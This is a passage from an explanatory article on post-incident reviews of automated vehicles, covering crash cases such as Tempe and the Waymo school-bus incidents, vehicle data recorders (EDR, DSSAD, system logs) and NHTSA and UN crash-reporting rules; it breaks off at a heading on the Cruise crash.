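# Reviewing an automated vehicle's decisions after an incident: records, verdicts and software changes

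## What a review of an automated vehicle's decision has to establish

A post-incident review of an automated vehicle examines how its driving software behaved in a crash, a near miss or a breach of traffic law. The developer's engineers, police forces, regulators and accident investigators carry out such reviews, using the vehicle's records and physical evidence. They try to establish what the software did, whether it should have done something else, and whether anyone must now change it.

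Three public bodies come up often in this subject. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal regulator that looks for vehicle safety defects and oversees recalls. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their probable cause but does not assign legal liability. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) is the United Nations forum where governments agree on common vehicle rules. It adopted the first global regulations for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

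### The automated driving system and its limits

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can together perform the whole "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* gives the UN definition of that task as "the real-time operational and tactical functions required to operate the vehicle". In practice, this means steering, braking, accelerating, signalling and making the moment-to-moment choices behind them. It does not include choosing the destination.

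NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report crashes, defines an ADS broadly. Under the order, a system counts as an ADS even if it works only in limited conditions, is a prototype, or has a safety operator at the wheel ready to take over.

The usual scale of automation comes from the engineering body SAE International and has six levels:

- Level 0: the human drives, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
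- Level 1: the car assists with steering or with speed, but not both at once.
- Level 2: the car assists with both at once, and the human must still watch the road and remains the driver.
- Level 3: the system drives in some conditions, and the human must take over when it requests this.
- Level 4: the system drives in some conditions and needs no human ready to take over.
- Level 5: the system drives in all conditions.

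The term "automated driving system" covers only Levels 3 to 5. The similar term "driving automation system" also covers Levels 1 and 2, as FAME's *Automated driving system (ADS)* (2024) points out.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns levels to the feature in use, not to the vehicle, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on the next. A reviewer therefore has to find out early which feature was engaged, because that determines who was supposed to be driving. SAE bases these roles on how the feature is designed, so a driver who stops watching the road while a Level 1 feature is running is negligent but is still the driver.

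*Requirements for the Next-Generation Autonomous Vehicle Ecosystem*, by Sahawneh, Alnaser and colleagues, lists among fatal autonomous vehicle accidents a Tesla that hit a roadside barrier in California in March 2018 with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 feature, so the car's detecting no hands on the wheel in the last seconds is relevant to a human driver's conduct, as it would not be in a driverless taxi.

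A feature's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its developer designed it for, which can include types of road, weather, speeds and hours of the day (Newly Possible, *Driving Automation Definitions*). For example, in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a study for the UK Department for Transport, Arnold and Perren (2022) considered a Level 4 vehicle that travels at no more than 20 mph and only on roads with a limit of 30 mph or less. If such a vehicle crashes on a 50 mph road, reviewers may be more interested in how it got there than in how well it braked.

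### One braking decision, from sensor to brake

Sahawneh and colleagues divide an automated vehicle's work into perception, decision making and action. Engineers commonly split decision making into prediction and planning, and refer to action as control.

When someone crosses the road ahead of an automated vehicle at night, the vehicle's software responds in four stages. Perception combines raw signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a type. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, which depends heavily on its type, because a bicycle and a parked car are likely to move very differently. Planning compares those predictions with the car's own possible paths and picks one, such as holding speed, slowing down, stopping or steering around the person. Control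 turns the chosen path into brake pressure and steering angle. The software repeats these stages many times a second, so "the decision to brake" is a long run of decisions, most of them to carry on.

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how the chain from sensing to braking can fail in more than one place. An Uber test vehicle, driving itself with a backup driver on board, killed a woman who was crossing the road with a bicycle. Sahawneh and colleagues give the timeline from the NTSB's preliminary report. The sensors registered her about 6 seconds before the impact. At the 43 mph they give for the car, that is roughly 115 metres away. The software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and predicted a different path each time. It did not determine that emergency braking was necessary until 1.3 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 25 metres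 away. Uber had disabled emergency braking during automated driving to limit erratic behaviour, and relied on the backup driver to step in.

Sahawneh and colleagues conclude that the vehicle sensed the woman but did not recognise her as a threat. However, their timeline suggests that the software did detect the need to brake, though very late, and that Uber had already removed its means of doing so. The problem in perception and prediction was that the object's type and expected path kept changing. The separate problem in control came from a choice that people at Uber had made long before that night. Knowing that the car saw her is therefore of limited use to a reviewer.

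A person elsewhere can also contribute to a driverless vehicle's decision through remote assistance, which means giving the vehicle information or advice without driving it. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems* separates this from remote monitoring (watching) and remote driving (operating the vehicle). The US robotaxi company Waymo states its position in the title of a 2026 blog post, *Advice, not control*. Its head of operations, quoted by Futurism, wrote that the ADS starts each request and can "decide to use or reject" the advice. Waymo also told the US senator Edward Markey that some staff could prompt a stopped vehicle to creep forward at 2 mph, though this had happened only in training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey,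 which put questions to seven companies, sees the practice as a reason to doubt how autonomous these vehicles are.

Remote assistance is too slow for an emergency. The Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* describes a Waymo vehicle in Santa Monica, California, that was travelling at 17 mph when a student came out quickly between two cars in a queue. The vehicle braked but struck the student. A remote agent became involved only after the impact, calling 911 and later directing the vehicle to the kerb. Remote advice matters most when the vehicle has already stopped and the software can't work out what is ahead.

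On 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. School Bus Fleet reports that several other vehicles passed the bus illegally. The automated driving system then sent remote assistance a prompt that, according to the NTSB, read "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended.

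If the ADS can reject advice, then accepting the agent's wrong answer was part of its own decision, and the error was not only human. A reviewer would want to know what the agent could see, how the prompt framed the question, and how much weight the software gives to a reply that contradicts its own sensors.

### Crashes, near misses and violations

For a review, an incident can be a crash, a near miss or a traffic violation. The NTSB investigated in Austin, for example, although there was no collision and nobody was hurt.

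NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A vehicle can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything. If an automated car brakes for no reason and the car behind swerves into a lamp post, the automated car is involved because its braking contributed to the crash.

Near misses have no such settled definition. They are encounters that came close to contact, and engineers measure closeness in various ways. Time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users would meet if both kept their current course and speed. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other arriving at it. The threshold for calling an encounter a near miss is a matter of choice.

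Arnold and Perren call violations "infractions", a term they take from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. An infraction is driving behaviour that would lead to prosecution or a civil penalty if a human driver had been responsible for it. The definition refers to a hypothetical human driver because a driverless car has no driver to prosecute.

A violation can lead to a crash or go unnoticed, and many crashes involve no violation by the automated vehicle. Regulators sometimes act on violations alone. NHTSA opened a defect inquiry into Waymo after one media report of a vehicle passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The opening document lists one incident, no crashes and no injuries, and estimates that the inquiry covers 2,000 vehicles.

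### The questions a review has to keep apart

"Was it the car's fault?" bundles together several questions that need different evidence and can have different answers. A review has to take them separately:

1. What happened? Where was everyone, how fast were they moving, and when?
2. What did the ADS do? What did it detect, predict, plan and command at each moment?
3. Why did it do that?
4. Should it have done otherwise?
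5. What, if anything, must change?

To establish why a vehicle made a decision, Sahawneh and colleagues offer a checklist that covers whether the sensors were working, whether the software identified the objects and judged the threat correctly, and whether its maps and any messages from other vehicles or the roadside were accurate. Their most useful item is whether the vehicle would have made the right decision with perfect data. If so, the planning software is probably sound and the fault lies in the data it was given.

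The contested part of a review is whether the ADS should have done otherwise, because the answer depends on the standard used. That standard could be what was physically possible, what the law required, or what a good human driver would have done. WP.29's new rules rely on the human comparison. UN News reports that they require an ADS to perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

Institutions also divide these questions among themselves. Arnold and Perren describe three investigations that might run in parallel after one British incident. The police would ask whether a human had committed an offence. A regulator would ask whether the vehicle had failed to meet the safety claims on which its approval was based. An independent body would look for lessons without assigning blame. The police can end their investigation without charging anyone while the regulator still has good reason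 to continue its own.

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A driverless car crosses a junction on a green light at the speed limit of 30 mph and collides with a van that has run the red. The car's log shows that the software detected the van three seconds before the impact, predicted that it would stop, and began to brake with half a second left. The car broke no rule and the van's driver caused the collision, but the car could have avoided it. Two seconds before the impact, the car was about 27 metres from the van's path, and hard braking on a dry road would have stopped it in roughly half that distance. Whether it *should* have braked at that point is a separate question that depends on whether the van was visibly failing to slow, because a car that brakes hard for every van approaching a red light would cause other crashes.

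If a high wall on the corner hid the van until half a second before the impact, the car couldn't avoid the crash and nobody would blame it. Reviewers might still find that the software had classified the van as a roadside sign for that half-second. The mistake would make no difference in this crash, but it could at a junction without a wall, so the developer would have a fault to fix even though the car wasn't to blame.

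### What is different from reviewing a human driver

After an ordinary crash, the police interview the drivers, but Sahawneh and colleagues note that with an ADS there is no driver to interview. There may instead be a record of what the software detected and commanded. This would be better evidence than a human driver's account, which relies on memory and often comes from someone with a stake in the outcome.

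Engineers can also rerun the decision by feeding the recorded sensor data into the same version of the software, then alter one input to see whether the output changes. This is impossible with a human driver, who cannot be returned to the same moment with the same knowledge. These checks depend on how much of the right data the vehicle stored. Sahawneh and colleagues complain that, without a record of how the software represented objects, outsiders could not tell whether the fault in the Tempe crash was a general one.

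The largest difference from investigating a human driver is that other vehicles may share the fault. Police can learn little about other drivers from one driver's lapse, but every vehicle running the same software is liable to make the same mistake in the same circumstances. Sahawneh and colleagues therefore argue that minor crashes of automated vehicles deserve more attention than those of human drivers, because a fault that causes minor damage in one crash may kill someone in another.

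The school-bus incidents followed this pattern. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo identified a software issue that contributed to several incidents in which its vehicles slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on. The company updated the software on 17 November 2025 and said it believed the vehicles now did better than human drivers in such situations. A recall followed in December. After the Austin event on 12 January, the safety researcher Philip Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had failed to fully address the problem. The vehicles did continue to pass buses, but it is less clear that the same fault was involved in Austin, where the vehicle stopped, requested help and received a wrong answer.

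A correction reaches the whole fleet, as a fault does. Arnold and Perren point out that a conventional vehicle rarely changes how it operates after approval, while a software update can change how an automated vehicle reacts from one day to the next. They expect updates to improve safety but acknowledge that one could reduce it.

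## What the vehicle records

An automated vehicle can carry three records of the same crash. The event data recorder (EDR) saves a few seconds of data on the car's motion and controls around an impact. The Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) is a regulated recorder of what the automated driving system was doing, such as when it was active and when it signalled a human to take over. The system log is the developer's own full record of sensor data, detected objects, predictions, plans and commands. People may call any of these "the black box", which is unhelpful because the EDR alone shows a reviewer a lot about the impact but almost nothing about the decision that led to it.

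### The event data recorder

In most cars the EDR is part of the module that fires the airbags, and the data it records still reflect that. It continually overwrites a temporary buffer with the latest data. When triggered, it copies the buffer into permanent memory, using stored charge if the crash has cut off the battery.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, sets the international rules for EDRs in cars and vans. The recorder must save an event in any of these cases:

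- The vehicle's forward or sideways speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds.
- An airbag or another single-use restraint fires.
- A device outside the cabin that protects pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet, deploys.

The recorder stores speed, accelerator position, brake status, steering angle and the state of several driver-assistance features twice a second for the five seconds before the impact. It stores the change in velocity a hundred times a second for up to a quarter of a second after the impact. The memory has to hold at least three events, and the recorder must lock any event in which an airbag fired so that later events can't overwrite it. The recorder must be impossible to switch off.

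The regulation leaves out audio, video, location, date, time and the vehicle's identification number. An EDR file alone therefore doesn't show where or when the crash happened, or what was in front of the car.

The timing of event data recorder (EDR) samples is also less precise than their labels suggest. UNECE allows the sample labelled "one second before" to come from any point between 1.1 seconds before the impact and the impact itself. A car at 30 mph covers about 15 metres in that time, so a reviewer who places it on a map using only EDR samples could be wrong by three car lengths.

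The US rule, known as Part 563, prescribes what an EDR must record but does not require manufacturers to fit one. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) estimates that 99.5 per cent of model year 2021 light vehicles had a compliant recorder. Part 563 used to require five seconds of data at two samples a second. The December 2024 rule raised this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second for seven kinds of data, including speed, brake status and steering, which increases the number of samples for each from 11 to 201.

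The longer period is based on a study that Virginia Tech carried out for NHTSA. In the first phase, the researchers found that existing recorders had missed the start of evasive steering in 80 per cent of rear-end crashes, 64 per cent of intersection crashes and 88 per cent of crashes where the car left the road. In the second phase, they used data from cars that volunteers drove in ordinary traffic, and found that 20 seconds would cover the driver's actions in 90 per cent of cases. The faster sampling is meant to capture brief actions, since a driver can press and release the brake within half a second and leave no trace in a record that takes two samples a second.

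Manufacturers do not have to comply yet. The 2024 rule set a date of 1 September 2027, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a final rule published in May, replaced that date with a phase-in. A quarter of a manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles must meet the new standard from 1 September 2028, half from 2029, three quarters from 2030 and all of them from 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032. For several years, US investigators will have to check which kind of recorder a crashed car carries.

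All of this research was about human drivers, and it isn't obvious how much of it applies to automated vehicles. The case for 20 seconds is that a person's braking and steering reveal what the person was trying to do. When software is driving, some of the same entries can mislead. UNECE defines the brake entry as the status of a device that detects whether someone pressed the pedal. A car whose software brakes without moving the pedal could therefore record "off" throughout a hard stop, and the reviewer would have to find the braking in the speed and acceleration data. The UN working group on recorders knows of the gap. It put off deciding what an EDR should record in an automated vehicle until it had worked out the overlap with the DSSAD, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the papers of UN vehicle working groups.

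### The DSSAD, from time stamps to images

The DSSAD began as an answer to the narrow legal question of whether the human or the system was driving. Since 2017, section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act has required cars with a highly or fully automated driving function to store the position and time whenever control passes between driver and system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or the system develops a technical fault. These records can prove or disprove a driver's claim that the system was driving.

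UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping on motorways, made this an international requirement in 2021. Its DSSAD stores a flag when the system is switched on, switched off or overridden, when it asks the driver to take over, when it carries out an emergency manoeuvre and when it detects a collision. Each flag has a date, a time to the second and, where relevant, a reason. The record can show that the system asked the driver to take over at 14:02:31 and that the driver took the wheel at 14:02:38, but it contains nothing about the traffic in between.

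The new UN rules, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185, go much further. They have largely the same content and cover automated driving systems in general. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a guidance paper of April 2026 divides the DSSAD's contents into two parts. The first is the list of time-stamped events, which now also includes leaving the operational design domain (ODD) and falling back to a safer state. The second is continuous data on the vehicle's motion and from its sensors, covering the period around a trigger such as a collision.

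That second part includes images. The drafts had not specified whether these were compulsory. A correction of April 2026, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), marked them "Mandatory" and set the interval from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. The working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, adopted amendments to both texts in May, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* lists data recording among the matters that changed before the final vote. With images from a regulated recorder, an outsider can check for the first time whether a pedestrian was in plain view without asking the developer.

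The term "detected objects" took more negotiation. In February 2026 the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed new wording on it and on the precision of the data, and the working group approved definitions that month, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The wording matters because software detects an object in stages. In the Tempe crash, the software kept changing its label for the woman. The record would put detection at about 6 seconds before the impact if an object counts as detected at the first sensor return, but might put it at barely more than a second before if the software must first settle on a type and a path. Both records would be accurate, but they would give very different impressions of how the system performed.

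The events that should trigger recording are also disputed, at least for lorries and buses. Their EDRs have triggers such as "sudden deceleration" and "last stop". The trade associations for vehicle makers and suppliers, OICA and CLEPA, argue in GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that these are unreliable signs of a crash, and that sudden deceleration would trigger recording too often for a vehicle to keep the data for several months. Their objection is reasonable, since a city bus brakes hard many times a week. But a heavy vehicle may not detect that it has brushed a cyclist, so a trigger that requires a detected collision could miss the incident.

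The scheme does not yet cover near misses. The working group left them to a second phase, and the concept and its contribution to safety need to be clarified first, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the group's March notes. As of February, the group had also not decided whether the storage should survive a fire.

#### What "adopted" means for these rules

WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, adopted the package on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Adoption did not immediately make the DSSAD compulsory anywhere, and the two texts enter law through different processes.

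Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those members of the draft on 30 July 2026. The regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day unless more than one fifth of the members object within six months, by the end of January 2027. Until then, it is legally still a draft.

Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs. Members are expected to start the process of adopting some or all of a new regulation into national law. A country that cannot do so tells the forum why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). China's representative told GRVA in January that China's rules build on the global text and add more detailed provisions, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

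In the US, the engineering body IEEE published a DSSAD standard, IEEE 1616.1, for Levels 3 to 5 in 2023. An IEEE group asked NHTSA to write it into Part 563. NHTSA declined in May 2026, saying that the request went beyond the rule under discussion and that it would keep treating the EDR and the DSSAD as distinct systems with separate regulatory paths. So a US robotaxi may have an EDR that meets federal rules but no regulated record of what its software was doing. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a voluntary best practice in 2020 on the data that driverless vehicles should collect for analyzing events.

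### The system log

Everything else is in the system log. A reviewer would look there for the software's list of objects at each moment, the type and speed it assigned to each, the paths it predicted, the plans it compared, the commands it sent to the brakes and steering, the software version and any exchange with remote assistance. The sequence of changing labels in the Tempe crash came from this kind of data and could not have come from an EDR.

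None of the recorder rules above sets the log's trigger, length or sampling rate, so developers decide these. Data volume limits their choices. A single eight-megapixel camera that stores one byte per pixel and records ten frames a second produces 80 megabytes per second before compression. General Motors told NHTSA that the longer EDR record would take up 8,260 bytes per event. One second from one camera is almost ten thousand times that, and a robotaxi carries many cameras as well as lidar and radar. Developers therefore have to choose what to compress, upload and discard. A log might hold the complete object list for a whole shift but raw images only for a few moments that some rule marked as interesting.

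The data a developer keeps limits what engineers can learn later. If the developer kept the raw sensor data, engineers can rerun the software on it and see whether it detects the pedestrian. If only the object list remains, they can see that the pedestrian was missing from it but can't easily tell whether the sensors failed to pick her up or the software discarded her.

A log may also fail to survive the crash. NHTSA had cited the powertrain computer in a 2007 Ford, which could hold more than 20 seconds of pre-crash data, as evidence that longer recording was feasible. According to NHTSA, Ford replied that the computer was a diagnostic tool with no reserve power and did not meet the crash-survival requirements. An EDR has to keep its data through standard crash tests, while a developer's log is built to do so only if the developer chooses.

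The larger difference is who controls each record. The log, the most detailed of the three, belongs to the party whose product is under review.

### One collision in three records

An invented crash shows how the records fit together. A car with a Level 3 feature is driving itself at 60 km/h in motorway traffic. Twelve seconds before the crash, it prompts the driver to take over because its operational design domain doesn't cover the roadworks ahead. The driver does nothing. Three seconds before the crash, the software detects a broken-down van in the lane about 50 metres ahead but classifies it as moving traffic. It starts to brake one second before impact, and the car hits the van at a little under 40 km/h. The car has an EDR that meets Regulation 160 and a DSSAD of the kind the 2026 rules describe.

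| Question | EDR | DSSAD | System log |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast was the car going, and how hard did it hit? | Yes | Speed and motion around the trigger | Yes, if the log survived |
| Was the software driving? | Hints only, from the status of assistance features | Yes | Yes |
| When did the car ask the driver to take over? | No | Yes, as a time stamp | Yes |
| Was the van in plain view? | No | Yes, from 7 seconds before the impact | Yes, if the developer kept the images |
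| What did the software classify the van as? | No | Perhaps, depending on what it stores about detected objects | Yes |
| Why did it brake so late? | No | No | In part, from the predicted paths and the plans it compared |

A longer recording would not fill the gaps in the EDR column. The car asked for a takeover 12 seconds before the crash, a period the new American recorders will cover, but Part 563 has no entry for such a request.

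The length of the recording does matter for the handover itself. Britain's Department for Transport gave the UN working group an example from an NTSB investigation, in which a car issued a first alert for 5 seconds and a second for 8 seconds before it reached a third. The first alert therefore began 13 seconds before the third, which is too far back for a five-second EDR or the DSSAD's images to capture. The GlobalAutoRegs summary describes the example as a case of extended recording. It is also a good argument for the time-stamped list, which uses very little memory and can cover the whole drive.

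The reviewer also has to line up the three records. The EDR counts backwards from the impact and has no clock time, while the DSSAD's flags carry a date and time to the nearest second. Regulation 157 requires the DSSAD to set a flag when the EDR triggers, which gives the two records one moment in common. But an error of one second is a third of the time the software had to react to the van. A proposed revision of Regulation 160 would add a synchronisation timer to the EDR, according to an entry on GlobalAutoRegs.

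### The Molly problem

A focus group at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, devised a test for records of this kind called the Molly problem. An empty self-driving vehicle hits a young girl named Molly as she crosses a road alone, and there are no witnesses. The problem is to decide what the vehicle should be able to recall and explain.

The group's questions are those a police officer would ask a human driver. Did the vehicle register a collision, and when and where did it happen? When did it recognise the risk? Did it detect Molly, and did it detect that she was a person? When and how did it respond? The group also asked whether the vehicle should be able to provide the same information if it had narrowly missed her.

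The EDR may not keep a record of the collision, because the car's speed may change too little to trigger it. Suppose the car weighs 1,800 kg and is travelling at 48 km/h, and Molly weighs 25 kg. If she is carried along with the car, the impact slows it by 48 × 25 / 1,825, or about 0.7 km/h. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared slows it by another 4.3 km/h in 150 milliseconds. The total is 5 km/h, but the recorder triggers only above 8 km/h. Unless an airbag fires or the car has a pop-up bonnet or something similar, the recorder will overwrite its buffer a few seconds later.

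A member of the public told NHTSA that the 8 km/h threshold could miss collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety suggested that automatic emergency braking should also trigger a recording. NHTSA answered that this was outside the scope of its rule. The proposed revision of Regulation 160 includes this trigger, but according to GlobalAutoRegs, countries could stop accepting approvals under the older versions only from 1 September 2031. The trigger also wouldn't start a recording of Molly's collision if the software never detected her and so never braked.

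The new DSSAD does much better, but only if something triggers it. Its images should show where Molly came from and whether anything hid her. Its data on detected objects should show when the software detected her, and its time stamps give the moment of the collision. This covers most of what the focus group wanted the vehicle to record, but it leaves out near misses and doesn't explain the software's decisions. If the record shows that the software classified Molly as an unknown object, a reviewer still has to find out why, and the only sources for that are the system log and the software itself.

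### The case for recording more, and the objections

Molly's case suggests some fairly cheap additions: a recording trigger sensitive enough to detect contact with a small person, a short record of near misses, and a copy of the software's object list in the regulated recorder as well as in the developer's log. The near-miss records would be the most valuable for preventing crashes, because near misses are far more common than crashes and a fault that shows up in one can be corrected before anybody is hurt. Without these records, an outside reviewer would probably never learn of most near misses.

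Cost is the objection that industry has pressed hardest. In comments on the American EDR rule that NHTSA reports, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents manufacturers, put the cost of longer recording at $5.40 per vehicle, plus $8.4 million per manufacturer for development and testing. NHTSA's own estimate, repeated in the 2026 rule, ranges from $0.87 per vehicle for a software change to $2.20 if new hardware is also needed. These per-vehicle costs are small compared with the price of a car. Timing is the harder problem, because suppliers finish the software for a new model about 18 months before production, and a larger memory can require bigger capacitors, a new circuit board and new crash tests.

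Manufacturers could also threaten to switch their recorders off. Part 563 applies only to vehicles that have an EDR, so a company that can't meet the deadline may lawfully do this. In 2024 NHTSA wrote that it did not share this concern, but seventeen months later it gave the same risk as a reason for the delay. The agency was also in a weak position to insist because it had never managed to estimate how many lives better data would save. A legal requirement to have a recorder, which Regulation 185 would impose for automated vehicles, would at least remove the option of switching it off.

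Privacy is a more serious concern for the DSSAD than for the EDR. In the US, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes EDR data the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee and limits who else may retrieve it. That works tolerably well for pedal positions but less well for fourteen seconds of video, because most of the people in it will be passers-by who neither own the car nor agreed to be filmed. A near-miss trigger would produce many more such clips. The usual solution is to record continuously, overwrite quickly and keep only what a trigger selects, so the choice of trigger affects privacy as much as safety.

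The IEEE group warned NHTSA that someone could plug into a car's diagnostic port after a crash and copy or delete the data, and proposed encrypted keys to prevent it. The EU has already partly addressed this problem. Its rule applying Regulation 160, available on EUR-Lex, provides for protecting the data against manipulation and making them available through a standard interface.

The objection about trade secrets is strongest for the data that reviewers most want. Unlike a speed trace, an object list with predicted paths and rejected plans reveals a good deal about how a company's software works, and a rival who collected enough of these lists could learn how the software weighs one risk against another. This is a reason to restrict who may read the data. It is a poor reason not to store them, because a regulator can keep files confidential but cannot recover data that the vehicle never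 saved.

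## Incident reports and control of the data

A record is what the vehicle stores during an incident, while a report is an account someone writes afterwards, usually for an authority. The report contains only what its writer knew and chose to include. When an automated vehicle crashes, the company that built or operates it usually holds the record and also writes the report. Outsiders start from the report, and for most crashes the public never sees anything else.

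This arrangement can fail in different ways. In 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise had a full record of a serious crash but left the worst part out of its reports. In a lawsuit over a 2019 Tesla crash, the two sides argued about whether Tesla had the crash record.

### The Standing General Order

In the US, the main duty to report comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which dates from 2021. The current version, the third amended order, took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to companies that NHTSA names and serves with the order, of which there were 106 in 2026 (NHTSA, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026). Private owners have no duty to report. Before the order, the agency heard of these crashes from the press, the police or companies that chose to report them (NHTSA, *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on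 Interim Guidance*, 2026).

The order covers crashes on public roads in which the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. An attempt to switch the system on counts even if the car rejected it. NHTSA chose 30 seconds to allow for handovers and for drivers who are confused about which mode the car is in. So a company must still report a crash if its software handed back control one second before impact.

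The deadline depends on the harm and on the level of automation:

| What happened | Automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, an airbag firing, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
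| Less damage, but the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle struck the automated vehicle | No report | No report |
| Near miss or traffic violation without a crash | No report | No report |

The deadline runs from the day the company receives "notice". A press article, a customer complaint or a lawsuit can count as notice, even if the company disputes the allegations or hasn't verified them. NHTSA wants reports while the evidence is fresh, so it accepts that the first ones will have gaps. A company that later learns something materially new about certain items, including the narrative and the availability of data, must file an update by the 15th of the following month. However, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* doesn't require the company to look for further details.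 A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA introduced the $1,000 threshold in 2025 to filter out the many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated one, because in its experience such reports rarely led to further action. The agency concedes that an automated vehicle can contribute to a crash while standing still. A car that keeps stopping for no good reason might be hit lightly from behind several times. The company would not have to report any of these crashes, even though together they would be evidence of a software fault.

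NHTSA also refused to add near misses to its crash-reporting order, citing the burden on industry. The order therefore does not cover events such as the Austin school-bus incident. The agency can still investigate such events if it learns of them from the press, as it did with Waymo's earlier school-bus violation, but relying on press reports is the haphazard method that the order was meant to replace.

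Some commenters asked for independent verification of the reports. NHTSA replied that verification would slow reporting, and that it makes its own inquiries where it sees a need. From mid-June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. Its contacts with the reporting companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. This is a respectable result for an early-warning system, though it doesn't show how many faults the reports missed.

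#### The 2026 renewal

In March 2026 NHTSA began renewing the order's clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires the White House budget office to approve federal demands for information. The notices describe a renewal "with modifications", which are the ones made in 2025. After receiving fourteen comments, NHTSA decided in May to keep the order in its current form and sent the renewal request to the budget office. The order, issued in April 2025, lasts three years. NHTSA is drafting a rule that would add the reporting duties to its permanent regulations.

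### The UN rules and California

The UN rules of June 2026 also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after deployment. They divide reportable events into "critical" occurrences, which are the most serious, and "significant" ones, which still matter for safety. Industry has objected that the thresholds are vague and would require reports of trivial events.

The American order avoids much of this problem by using facts that a company can check, such as whether an ambulance took someone to hospital or an airbag fired. NHTSA says it defined a crash broadly and objectively to limit the need for "subjective judgment calls". However, a vehicle can behave dangerously without meeting any of these criteria. A category such as "significant" could cover a vehicle that drove through a red light and hit nobody, but someone at the company would have to judge what is significant. Two companies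 with identical fleets could then report very different numbers of events.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies that test automated vehicles to report, within 10 days, any collision that causes death, injury or any amount of damage. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic rule, and the manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV. The state therefore has a record of some violations that are not reported to NHTSA under the federal order. NHTSA wants consistent federal requirements to replace what it calls an onerous "patchwork" of state rules, and it encourages states to align their forms with its own.

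### What a company may keep from the public

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but a company may ask it to treat three items as confidential business information: the system's version, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. NHTSA still receives all three but withholds them from the public until its chief counsel rules on the request.

The narrative is the only part of the form that describes the crash as a sequence of events. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, supports the order but told NHTSA that companies can use this exception to redact critical details. Tesla had done so for every robotaxi crash. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to redact its reports fully, until it released all 17 narratives in May 2026.

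Electrek judged that the automated system was not to blame for most of the crashes. But two of the narratives described crashes in Austin that happened while a remote employee was driving the car. Both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In one of the crashes, in July 2025, the system failed to move the car forward and the monitor asked for help. Electrek (2026) reports that the remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb.

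Without the narrative, a reader of the public file would have taken this for a planning or control error by the software. A reviewer who has read it would instead ask why the software got stuck, what the remote operator could see, and whether the car should have let a person drive it into a kerb. These questions would lead to quite different corrections.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

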